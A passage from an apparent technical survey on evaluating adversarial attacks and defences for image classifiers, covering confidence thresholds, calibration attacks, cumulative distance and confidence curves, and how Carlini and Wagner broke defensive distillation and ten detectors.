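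Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing how well detectors trained without confident errors can catch them. Yang and colleagues trained the detectors on the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack and tested them on other attacks. LID scored between 0.984 and 0.991 on three attacks that, like Carlini–Wagner with κ = 0, tend to stop near the boundary. It scored only 0.763 on projected gradient descent and 0.610 on the fast gradient sign method, which continue to the limit of their perturbation budget. These attacks differ in more than confidence, but the gap is what one would expect if LID had mainly learned to recognise inputs near the boundary.

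Very high confidence can also make an attack easier to detect. Ozbulak and colleagues propose flagging any image whose top logit is far above those of genuine images in the same class. This check takes little compute and raises few false alarms, but they acknowledge that an attacker who knows of the threshold can cap the logits during the search.

Raising κ does not defeat every detector. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) combined a confidence check with K-density, a measure of how closely an input's inner features resemble those of training images. A version of the Carlini–Wagner attack designed to fool K-density did so with κ = 0, but its examples failed the confidence check. With κ = 5, none of its examples on MNIST or CIFAR-10 got past K-density. This result covers only one attack at one higher setting, so it shows that passing one check can conflict with passing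 the other, but does not rule out images that pass both.

### Rejecting low-confidence inputs

A simpler defence is to refuse to answer when the highest probability is below some threshold τ. The upper bound above means that any τ over 50% rejects every example whose margin is barely above zero, so running the attack with κ = 0 does not measure the defence's strength. With ten classes and τ = 60%, the attacker needs a margin of at least 0.4, and 2.6 is always enough.

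Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, trained networks with this kind of rejection in mind. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to be confident in the true class everywhere within the budget ε, but teaches it nothing about what lies outside. Their method teaches it to lose confidence as the perturbation grows. For an attacked image with true class *y*, the network must reproduce the target

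$$\tilde y=\lambda\cdot\text{onehot}(y)+(1-\lambda)\cdot\tfrac{1}{K},\qquad \lambda=\left(1-\min\Big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\Big)\right)^{10}$$

where onehot(*y*) puts all the probability on the true class and 1/*K* spreads it evenly. The exponent of 10 makes the fall steep. With ten classes, a perturbation of a tenth of the budget lowers the target for the true class from 100% to 41%, and half the budget lowers it to 10.1%, barely above an even spread. Half of each training batch consists of unaltered images, so that the network stays confident on those. The hope is that it will also be unsure about perturbations larger than ε, or of a different kind, and that the threshold will catch them.

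The usual fixed-budget attack is a poor test of this defence. It raises the cross-entropy loss by lowering the probability of the true class, and it can do so by spreading probability over all the others. An answer with 11% on each of nine wrong classes has a very high loss, but the threshold rejects it. Stutz and colleagues instead maximise the adversarial probability itself:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{k\neq y}\;p_k(x+\delta)$$

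The attack starts from the original image as well as from random points, and takes up to 1,000 steps. It keeps a step only if the step raises the objective, and otherwise reduces the step size. This backtracking stopped the search from oscillating.

The confidence threshold τ is set so that the network accepts 99% of the unaltered images it classifies correctly. For each test image, the most confident error found by any attack or restart is recorded. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) describes a similar tool for the CleverHans attack library. The tool also concentrates computing time on images whose errors have not yet passed the threshold.

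The best single run badly overstated the robustness of the new method on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. It produced accepted errors at a rate of 23.6%, while combining seven attacks, with 84 restarts in total, raised the rate to 39.1%. For a network with ordinary adversarial training, one strong run was nearly enough, as the same comparison gave 52.1% and 56.0%.

The next table gives the error rates with all attacks combined. An image counts as an error if any attack produces a wrong answer that passes the threshold. The rates exclude images for which nothing within the budget passes. Both networks could reject inputs and were trained only on L∞ perturbations of the size in the third column.

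| Dataset | Training | L∞ as in training | Larger L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary adversarial | 1.7% | 100% | 81.5% |
| MNIST | Confidence-calibrated | 7.4% | 11.9% | 0.3% |
| SVHN | Ordinary adversarial | 56.0% | 88.4% | 99.4% |
| SVHN | Confidence-calibrated | 39.1% | 53.1% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary adversarial | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Confidence-calibrated | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% |

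The new method did worse than ordinary adversarial training against the attack used in training on two of the three datasets. It did better against attacks it had not trained on and was more accurate on unaltered images. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, its error without rejection was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for ordinary adversarial training.

Much of that advantage may come from attacks that were too weak. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) trained networks by the same method and compared the backtracking attack with a new one that also seeks confident errors but tries several step sizes. Its measure is robustness with detection, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

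| Dataset | Attack type used in training: backtracking | Attack type used in training: new attack | Unseen attack type: backtracking | Unseen attack type: new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.5% | 83.2% | 85.3% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | 64.1% | 45.3% | 62.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.7% | 27.7% | 38.2% | 8.8% |

On MNIST most of the robustness survived. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, robustness to unseen attacks, which was the purpose of the method, almost disappeared.

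*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) suggests a reason to distrust the confidence threshold. Training adjusts the probability of the true class, but the true class is unknown at test time, so the defence has to use the highest probability instead. When the network is wrong, the highest probability belongs to another class, and nothing in the training ensures that it will be low. The paper instead trains a second output to estimate the probability of the true class.

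### Attacks on confidence alone

An attacker can also do harm without changing the predicted label. If a hospital sends a model's uncertain cases to a doctor, lowering the model's confidence gives the doctor unnecessary work, and raising it keeps cases that need attention from reaching the doctor. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that make the model underconfident, overconfident, randomly confident or as badly calibrated as possible. These attacks keep the predicted label, so a test that counts only changed labels would miss them.

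The softmax bounds also limit how far an attack can lower the model's confidence without changing its prediction. With 1,000 classes, the predicted class can still rank first with a probability of a fraction of a percent. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) gives an example with a photograph of a Samoyed. One perturbation with ε = 0.03 made the network answer "Eskimo dog" with 76% confidence. Another of the same size left the answer correct but reduced its confidence to 2.3%, which means the probability was spread over at least 44 classes. The paper reports that training on such examples is an effective defence against them.

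*The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends these attacks to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as a citation network. The attacker alters the graph so that confidence shifts while the labels stay the same.

When a language model states its confidence in words, there is no margin for κ to control. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) attacked the stated confidence of GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B. In most cases the attacks increased GPT-4's calibration error. For Llama, lowering the confidence could appear to reduce this error, probably because the model was already overconfident. A change in calibration error is therefore not a reliable measure of an attack's success, and a tester should also report the change in confidence on each example.

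All these attacks can only show that a model's confidence is fragile. *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) instead groups a classifier's predictions by confidence and computes an upper limit on how badly calibrated each group can become under any L2 perturbation up to a given size. On 11 medical image tasks, the method certified substantially more than simpler approaches. The limit depends on an estimate of how fast the confidence can change near each image, so it is only as reliable as that estimate.

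## Reporting results as distributions over examples

An attack on one image produces two numbers, the size of the perturbation and the adversarial probability. A test on 1,000 images produces 1,000 such pairs, which papers usually reduce to a success rate and an average distance. This summary can make a weak attack look better than a strong one. Plotting the cumulative distributions of distance and confidence preserves information that the summary omits.

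### The two curves

Let $d_i$ be the size of the smallest successful perturbation that the attack finds on example *i*, or infinity if it finds none. Over *n* examples, the distance distribution is the share whose distance is at most ε:

$$F_D(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{number of examples with } d_i\le\varepsilon}{n}$$

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, defined this quantity for L∞ distances and called it "adversarial frequency".

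Let $p_i$ be the adversarial probability of the image that the attack returns. The confidence distribution is the share of examples whose adversarial probability is at most *p*:

$$F_P(p)=\frac{\text{number of examples with } p_i\le p}{n}$$

The height of the distance curve at ε, $F_D(\varepsilon)$, is the share of images on which the attack succeeds with a perturbation no larger than ε. For an untargeted attack, $1-F_D(\varepsilon)$ is the robust accuracy if the test includes images the model already misclassifies and gives them a distance of zero. Many testers leave those images out, in which case robust accuracy is the model's ordinary accuracy multiplied by $1-F_D(\varepsilon)$. If a model has 80% accuracy and the attack fools it on half of the images it gets right, its robust accuracy is 40%. For a targeted attack, $1-F_D(\varepsilon)$ is the share of images that the attack could not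 move into the chosen class, and the model may still assign them to another wrong class.

A stronger attack finds closer adversarial examples, so its distance curve is higher. It also reaches higher adversarial probabilities within a given budget, so fewer examples stay at or below any *p* and its confidence curve is lower. Plotting $1-F_P(p)$, the share of examples above *p*, instead makes the stronger attack's curve the higher one in both plots.

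A measured distance curve lies on or below the true one because an attack can miss closer examples. The gap can be large. For an MNIST network trained against L∞ perturbations, *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports a robust accuracy more than 22 percentage points lower with its own attack than with projected gradient descent. Confidence curves from fixed-budget attacks can also make the model look better than it is, because a better search might find more confident errors within the same budget.

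### A distance curve for ten images

Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly, and an L2 attack fools it at distances of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.8, 2.2 and 3.0. On the tenth image the attack fails. The distance curve then has these heights:

| Budget ε | Share fooled | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 90% |
| 1.0 | 30% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.0 | 70% | 30% |
| 3.0 | 90% | 10% |
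| 10 | 90% | 10% |

The attack succeeds on half of the images within a distance of 1.5. When the failure is ranked last, the fifth and sixth distances are 1.3 and 1.6, so the median is 1.45. The median accounts for the failure without requiring a distance for it, and it is finite as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the images.

One infinite distance makes the mean infinite, but not the median. Testers therefore average only the successes, which here gives 13.0/9 = 1.44. This is close to the median by coincidence. Because this average leaves out the failure, it would still be 1.44 if the attack had failed on a hundred more images.

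Suppose a weaker attack finds the same distances but also fails on the images at 2.2 and 3.0. Its mean distance is 7.8/7 = 1.11, which looks like a 23% improvement, but the median is still 1.45. The weaker attack's curve matches the other up to a distance of 1.8, then stays flat at 70% while the other rises to 90%.

### Averages over successes only

The same trap appears in the experiment in which Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties. When some attacks failed, they averaged only the successful ones. Their results on MNIST with the tanh substitution include:

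| Penalty | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_2$, softmax difference: average distance | 4.55 | 3.22 | 2.93 |
| $f_2$: success rate | 80% | 44% | 18% |
| $f_6$, logit difference: average distance | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
| $f_6$: success rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For the hardest targets, $f_2$ failed on 82% of instances, so its distance curve never rises above 18% and its median is infinite, while the curve for $f_6$ reaches 100%. Averaged over successful attacks alone, $f_2$ appears to need less than half the distance of $f_6$. This average even falls as the targets get harder, presumably because only the easiest images remain in it.

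Other effects can outweigh this selection effect. When Carlini and Wagner used projection instead of tanh, the average for $f_2$ rose from 3.49 to 15.06 to 18.90 as its success rate fell from 83% to 74% to 53%. An average over successes can therefore mislead in either direction.

In a comparison by Bastani and colleagues, the better attack had the larger average perturbation. They compared L-BFGS with an algorithm that looks for the nearest adversarial example within the region around an image where the network is exactly linear. They counted only changes of up to 20 levels out of 255. On an MNIST network, L-BFGS found adversarial examples for 1.32% of images, with an average change of 11.9 levels, while the new algorithm found them for 7.15%, with an average of 12.4. The new algorithm's average was higher because the additional examples it found were farther from the original images on average.

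They call the average over successes "adversarial severity", and smaller values are worse. They consider frequency more important and use severity to distinguish networks with similar frequencies. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) repeats both definitions and also ranks frequency above severity.

Averaging over successes is still common. *Towards Leveraging the Information of Gradients in Optimization-based Adversarial Attack* (2018) also reports such an average, alongside the success rate. Comparing these averages is fair if every attack succeeds on every image. Otherwise, the tester can compare averages over the images on which all the attacks succeed and report the failures separately.

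### Which attack draws the curve

A distance curve describes a model as one attack sees it, and another attack can reverse the ranking of two models. Bastani and colleagues fine-tuned their MNIST network on adversarial examples from each of their two algorithms, then measured all the networks with both. The share of images fooled within 20 levels was:

| Network | Measured with L-BFGS | Measured with the new algorithm |
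|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Fine-tuned on L-BFGS examples | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Fine-tuned on the new algorithm's examples | 1.12% | 5.03% |

The network trained on L-BFGS examples is the most robust when measured with L-BFGS, but it hardly improved when measured with the stronger algorithm. These figures also depend on the rule for counting an attack as successful. To guard against rounding errors, Bastani and colleagues counted an L-BFGS example only if its margin was at least 0.15, and found that a stricter rule would have lowered the count considerably.

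If a tester runs several attacks, the curve should use the smallest distance that any of them found on each image. Using only the attack with the best overall success rate can understate the model's error rate. *New CleverHans Feature* gives an example with two images and two attacks, where each attack fools the model on a different image. The model's error rate is 50% under either attack alone, but 100% against an attacker who can try both. With *n* attacks that each fool the model on a different one of *n* images, the error rate is 1/*n* under the best single attack and 100% under all of them combined.

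A tester can also build a distance curve from a fixed-budget attack by repeating it at several budgets, each of which gives one point. *Playing it Safe* (2019) did this with projected gradient descent and fitted a normal distribution to the results, which matched well at small budgets. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) plotted success against distortion, calling the plots "operating characteristics", and ran an L2 version of projected gradient descent at target distortions from 1 to 6.

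A single fast gradient step can overshoot, so its raw success rate may fall as the budget ε grows. To plot a cumulative curve, which cannot fall, the tester should record the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each image and count it as successful at every larger budget.

Several points on the curve are much more informative than one. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* reports the robust accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network at five L∞ budgets. One of the attacks it uses is DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary.

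| Budget ε | DeepFool | Projected gradient descent, 100 restarts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 93.2% | 91.9% | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 83.4% | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| 0.07 | 61.5% | 40.4% | 21.1 |
| 0.09 | 33.2% | 12.8% | 20.4 |
| 0.11 | 13.1% | 2.4% | 10.7 |

Testing only at 0.03 would make the attacks look about equally strong, while testing only at 0.07 would show a 21-point gap.

### A confidence curve for ten images

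Papers seldom plot adversarial probability as a cumulative curve, so the example below comes from the definition and not from a published plot. Suppose one fast gradient step of fixed size leaves ten images with adversarial probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.20, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99. A Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 0 changes the label of all ten images, and its probabilities all lie between 0.42 and 0.50, since an example with a margin barely above zero can hardly exceed 50%. The curves are:

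| Probability *p* | Fast gradient: share at or below *p* | Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0: share at or below *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 40% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 100% |

The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the model on every image, while the fast gradient step certainly failed on the image at 0.02, since the top class among ten always has a probability of at least 0.1. But the Carlini–Wagner attack looks much weaker above 0.5, where six of the fast gradient errors lie and none of its own do. This is because its settings made it stop at the decision boundary. *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) calls it a "zero-confidence" attack for this reason, and calls the fast gradient sign method a "fixed perturbation" attack.

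On the linear classifier from the earlier sections, the Carlini–Wagner attack looks weaker than a fast gradient step when κ = 0, but it produces the more confident error when both attacks use the same L2 distance. With κ = 0, it reaches a probability of 50% at a distance of 0.346. At a distance of 0.491, it can reach a margin of 0.5 and a probability of 62%. A fast gradient step of the same length changes each of the four values by 0.245, which gives a margin of 0.27 and a probability of 57%.

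Confidence curves are therefore comparable if both attacks have the same budget in the same norm. To test the Carlini–Wagner attack this way, the tester can raise κ on each image and keep the most confident example that fits the budget. The other fair comparison is to require every attack to reach the same κ and show the distance curves as well, because the stronger attack then needs a smaller perturbation.

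Dziedzic and Krishnan found that confidence does not rise consistently with κ. A κ of about 10 could bring the adversarial probability close to 100% when the attack was very strong, but the average probability over all their runs was highest with κ near 1,000.

*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) measured the average confidence of thousands of small CIFAR-10 networks under the fast gradient sign method. As the perturbation budget ε grew, the networks' confidence in their wrong answers rose and then fell.

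### Denominators and failed attacks

The confidence curve includes every example, whether or not the attack succeeded. In the fast gradient example, three of the ten images have an adversarial probability above 90%. Six images are above 50% and are therefore certain successes, and the three are half of those six. The average probability is 0.57 over all ten images and 0.84 over the six. All four numbers are correct, but the two calculated from only six images don't measure how often the attack works.

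*VisualMontage* (2026), which tests attacks on AI agents that interpret images, makes these denominators explicit. Its high-confidence success rate is the share of all cases in which the attack succeeds and the agent's confidence reaches a preset threshold. Its average confidence covers successes only. If an agent gives a usable verdict but no confidence, the case still counts towards the ordinary success rate, but it cannot count as a high-confidence success. (The threshold's symbol is also κ, but it is a confidence between 0 and 1, not a margin.)

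The error rates that Stutz and colleagues report are close to $1-F_P$ at the rejection threshold, but their denominator leaves out some rejected images.

Testers also need to record the right probability when an attack fails. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) comes closest to the comparison of confidence distributions described above. It gives histograms of confidence for networks tested on recordings of spoken words, after Carlini–Wagner attacks and projected gradient descent. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the two networks with the most confident predictions also had the fewest successful attacks. The paper attributes this to the attack often failing to change the class, so that much of the confidence belonged to correct answers.

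The adversarial probability avoids this confusion because it is always the probability of a wrong answer. If the model still assigns 95% probability to the right answer, the adversarial probability is at most 5%. When the code returns a placeholder for a failed attack, such as a grey image, the tester should use the highest adversarial probability reached during the search instead.

### Sampling error

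A curve from 1,000 images is only an estimate of the curve for all the images the model might receive. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a band that contains the whole underlying curve with a probability of at least 95%. The band extends above and below the measured curve by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

| Examples | Half-width of the 95% band |
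|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 |

With 1,000 images, a measured height of 50% means an underlying height between about 46% and 54%. With ten images, the band is so wide that the curve is useful only as an illustration. Halving the width takes four times as many images. For a single budget chosen in advance, an ordinary confidence interval is narrower, at about ±3.1 percentage points for 1,000 images and a height of 50%.

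The inequality assumes independent, randomly chosen examples. Attacking all nine wrong classes of 1,000 images gives 9,000 distances, but a fragile image tends to be fragile for many targets, so the band should still use *n* = 1,000. The band accounts only for the random choice of images, not for variation between training runs or closer adversarial examples that the attack missed. If the attack is weak, the true distance curve can lie well above the band.

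When two attacks run on the same images, comparing them image by image is more sensitive than checking whether their bands overlap. If one attack finds the shorter distance on 80 of 100 images, that is strong evidence of a difference, even if the two curves are less than 0.14 apart.

### The Gaussian process hybrid

Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, replaced the last layer of image classifiers with a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts from similarity to training examples and is less certain far from them. They tested the hybrid models with the fast gradient sign method and the untargeted L2 Carlini–Wagner attack.

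On MNIST, the hybrid's error rate rose much more slowly with the fast gradient step size than that of an ordinary network. The Carlini–Wagner attack gave these results on 1,000 images from each dataset:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on the ordinary network | 0 | 0 |
| Failures on the hybrid | 381 | 207 |
| Average extra distance on the hybrid, successes only | 0.529 | 0.071 |

(The MNIST pixels ran from −1 to 1, so 0.529 is about 0.26 on the usual scale.)

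These results show that an attacker using this code with its default settings would have had more trouble with the hybrid. On the 381 images where the attack failed, the search missed adversarial examples that exist. The attack had no distance limit, so any valid image that the hybrid labels differently counts as one. The hybrid classified 99.3% of MNIST test digits correctly, so for any picture of a 3 there are thousands of such images, all at a finite distance.

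Bradshaw and colleagues warned that they had not tuned the attack. The hybrid has no logits, so they calculated the logit differences that a softmax would need to produce the same probabilities. The hybrid's output layer keeps each of its ten probabilities between about 0.0001 and 0.999, so the reconstructed margin cannot fall below −9.1. When the hybrid is very certain, the margin is close to that minimum and barely changes with the pixels. The gradient is then close to zero, which may be why the search failed.

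Their fast gradient results also suggest gradient masking. On MNIST, adversarial examples made on an ordinary network caused more errors on the hybrid than examples made on the hybrid itself. An attacker with full access to the hybrid could have used the same examples, so the direct attack underestimated how many errors such an attacker could cause.

Placeholders for failures also distort the results if they are treated as distances. For each failure, the code returned an image of zeros, which is uniform grey on this scale. These failures form a clump at about 25 in the histogram comparing the MNIST distances image by image. Including them as real distances would raise the average difference from 0.529 to almost 10. Leaving them out biases the average the other way, because the remaining 619 images are probably the easier ones.

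When the attack succeeded, its examples were close to the decision boundary. On the ordinary MNIST network, the average log-probability of the true class was −0.718, which corresponds to a typical probability of 49%. The predicted wrong class could therefore have a probability of little more than 50%, so a confidence curve for these examples would rise steeply around that value.

In *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018) varied how sharply a Gaussian process's decision surface curves. Highly optimised attacks tended to work better on sharply curved surfaces, and less optimised attacks on flatter ones. Grosse et al. concluded that curvature changes the kind of attack needed to succeed, which suggests that a Gaussian process can resist one kind of attack and remain vulnerable to another.

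### The variational information bottleneck

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, trained networks to pass each image through a noisy internal code. Training favours codes that predict the class and penalises keeping other information about the image. The researchers hoped the code would discard small adversarial changes.

One ImageNet test used the 30 images that the bottleneck network classified correctly among the first 40 in the validation set. The Carlini–Wagner attack's target label was "soccer ball" for every image. The attack produced that label on 17 of the 30 images (57%), while it always succeeded against two networks without a bottleneck. But all 30 attacks on the bottleneck network changed the label, so its robust accuracy under this attack, with no distance limit, was zero.

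With only 30 images, the 95% interval for the share of attacks that missed the target runs from about 27% to 61%. All the attacks had the same target class, and another might have been easier or harder to reach. The average L2 distance was 43.3 for the bottleneck network, compared with 6.5 for a similar network without the bottleneck and 14.4 for the original Inception ResNet v2. Alemi and colleagues do not state whether the 43.3 average includes the 13 attacks that missed, so it may not be the average distance needed to reach the target.

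They also used the Carlini–Wagner and fast gradient attacks on 1,000 MNIST images. Networks without a bottleneck had 0% accuracy on the Carlini–Wagner examples, while bottleneck networks did significantly better over a broad range of settings. Bottleneck networks were also more accurate on the fast gradient examples.

In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues (2021) re-examined the method. They reproduced large gains on MNIST against the fast gradient sign method, but noticed that accuracy was too high at ε = 0.5. An attacker can turn every image grey with perturbations of that size, so no classifier should do better than the 10% expected from guessing. The bottleneck networks did, which meant that their gradients were not leading the attack to the worst perturbations.

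They then ran projected gradient descent at ε = 0.2, with 40 steps and an increasing number of random restarts. With enough restarts, the bottleneck networks' robust accuracy fell to zero. This makes a weak search a more likely explanation for the 13 misses than real robustness. It does not directly overturn the ImageNet result, because Korshunova and colleagues did not repeat that attack.

Korshunova and colleagues tested a related bottleneck method on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Even some networks with no defence scored above the 45.8% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported for an adversarially trained network when the attack was a single run of projected gradient descent with 20 steps. A stronger combination of attacks, with up to 200 steps and ten restarts, reduced the undefended networks' accuracy to zero. The bottleneck networks' accuracy varied widely between training runs that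 differed only in random seed, and the best network kept 15.8%. Korshunova and colleagues could not explain the variation, and they considered it unsettled whether the bottleneck adds any robustness.

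## Testing a defence and recognising a failed attack

The Gaussian process hybrid and the information bottleneck probably appeared robust because the search for adversarial examples was weak. Weak searches had already misled researchers about defensive distillation, which seemed to stop existing attacks until Carlini and Wagner showed that those attacks failed for numerical reasons and that adversarial examples still lay close to the original images.

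### Defensive distillation

Engineers first used distillation to compress a large network, by training a smaller one to reproduce its probabilities. The defence instead uses two networks of the same size, and a softmax that divides every logit by a temperature *T*:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature flattens the probabilities. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2% at *T* = 1, but 33.9%, 33.2% and 32.9% at *T* = 100. The defence has four steps:

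1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at temperature *T*.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature, and record its probabilities as "soft labels".
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, again at temperature *T*.
4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

A soft label contains more information than a class name because it can show that a handwritten 7 looks a little like a 1. The defence's inventors hoped that the second network would overfit less and therefore have fewer blind spots. Carlini and Wagner report that, in the first tests, the defence cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. On MNIST, the rate was 91% at a temperature of 1, 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100.

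The change of temperature in step 4 defeated the attacks. During training at *T* = 100, the softmax divides the second network's logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. At a temperature of 1 the division stops, but the logits stay large. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute values of an image's logits averaged 5.8 on the ordinary network and 482 on the distilled one, 83 times as much.

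Multiplying the logits 4, 2 and 1 by 83 gives 332, 166 and 83. The predicted class stays the same, but the probability of the second class falls to about 10⁻⁷², and 32-bit arithmetic rounds anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. The gradient of the softmax also rounds to zero, so it gives the attack no direction in which to change the input. L-BFGS, DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method failed for this reason. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack did too in the original tests, because it used the probabilities.

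A version of the saliency map attack that used the logits failed for a different reason. It gives every logit equal weight, so it rejects a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 if the same pixel would raise the least likely class's logit by 15. The network still wouldn't predict the least likely class, so the increase in its logit doesn't matter, but distillation magnifies such differences between logits.

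Carlini and Wagner point out that dividing the logits by *T* before the softmax would restore the gradients for L-BFGS. The same change did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and they could not explain why.

Their own attack works on logit differences and succeeded on every image under all three norms. For random targets, the average distances were:

| Norm | Dataset | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Increase |
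|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| L∞ | MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| L∞ | CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |
| L0 | MNIST | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| L0 | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 | 15% |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added "almost no value". This is a fair judgement of its security, because a defence that fails on every image at an L2 distance of 0.60 provides no real protection. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that distance changes each value by less than 3 levels out of 255. But the conclusion understates the effect on the distances themselves, since distillation nearly doubled the L2 and L∞ distances on CIFAR-10.

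Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at distillation temperatures from 1 to 100 and found a correlation of −0.05 between temperature and average L2 distance. So on MNIST, raising the temperature made the old attacks fail more often without moving the adversarial examples further from the original images. This test did not include CIFAR-10, so it can't explain the increase in distance there. Distillation may have moved the decision boundary slightly, or the attack may have been worse at finding small perturbations on a network with much larger logits.

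Carlini and Wagner also had a second way to break the defence, which did not use the distilled network's gradients. They generated high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network, and these also fooled the distilled one.

### Ten detectors

After distillation, many researchers tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. They first ran their ordinary L2 attack, as an attacker unaware of the detector would, and then adapted it to each detector.

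The ordinary attack was enough to discredit several detectors. One, a small network that takes the output of the classifier's inner layers as input, had caught 99% of fast gradient examples on CIFAR-10. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of their attack's examples and also flagged 28% of ordinary images. Another detector looked for unusual pixel patterns. It worked well on MNIST, but only because MNIST images almost always have black borders and the attack had made them slightly grey. On CIFAR-10, it found no difference between adversarial and ordinary images.

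To evade a detector deliberately, the attacker has to fool the classifier and the detector at once. Carlini and Wagner combined the two into a single classifier with one additional class, "adversarial". If $D(x)$ is the detector's output, positive when it flags the image, the additional class has the logit

$$z_{\text{adv}}=(D(x)+1)\cdot\max_i z_i$$

As long as the largest ordinary logit is positive, the logit added for the detector exceeds it exactly when the detector flags the image. The attacker can then run the usual attack on the combined classifier.

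Suppose the logits are 3 for dog, 3.5 for cat and 1 for bird, the target is "cat", and *D* = 0.4. The classifier already outputs "cat", but the additional logit is 1.4 × 3.5 = 4.9, so the margin is 3.5 − 4.9 = −1.4 and the search continues. If it reaches an image with the same three logits and *D* = −0.1, the additional logit falls to 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.15 and the margin becomes +0.35, so the image fools both the classifier and the detector.

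This formula uses the detector's raw output rather than a probability so that a single trade-off constant *c* works throughout the search. The original attack uses logits for the same reason.

A detector based on dropout, which switches off random neurons, showed why this matters. It runs the network 30 times with different neurons off and flags an image if the answers vary too much. Because the detector measures variation in probabilities, the formula above did badly against it, and it still caught 60% of the examples. Carlini and Wagner then fixed several random choices of neurons in advance and added up the ordinary logit penalty over the resulting networks. An image that fools all of these networks will probably fool a new random choice too. This version succeeded 98% of the time.

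To attack a third kind of detector, which measures how closely an image's inner features resemble those of training images, Carlini and Wagner used a separate penalty in the objective. This penalty falls to zero once the image looks more typical than half of the training set. They ran the ordinary attack first and then added the penalty, so that each stage could have its own *c*.

The average L2 distances against an attacker who knows the detector were:

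| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | 0.169 |
| Additional "adversarial" class | 2.26 | less than 5% further |
| Separate network that reads the pixels | 2.31 | less than 5% further |
| Separate network that reads inner layers | not tested | 0.227 |
| Blurring the image first | no increase | no increase |
| Similarity to training images | 3.81 | ineffective even against the ordinary attack |
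| Variation under dropout | 3.68 | 1.1 |

On CIFAR-10, only the dropout detector resisted the attack at all, making the necessary distance about five times larger (the first version of the paper gives an increase of only 95%). Carlini and Wagner consider it the one detector they did not completely break, though the altered CIFAR-10 images still looked unchanged. On MNIST, the changes needed to beat the last two detectors were starting to show.

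Keeping the detector's parameters secret would not have helped much. When the attacker trained a copy of the "adversarial" class defence on different images and attacked the copy, 98% of the examples also fooled the original detector. Their distances were 4% larger than without a defence.

### Gradient masking

Distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist near the input. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studies the form that comes from a defence's design, which it calls obfuscated gradients. It distinguishes three causes and gives a way to adapt the attack to each.

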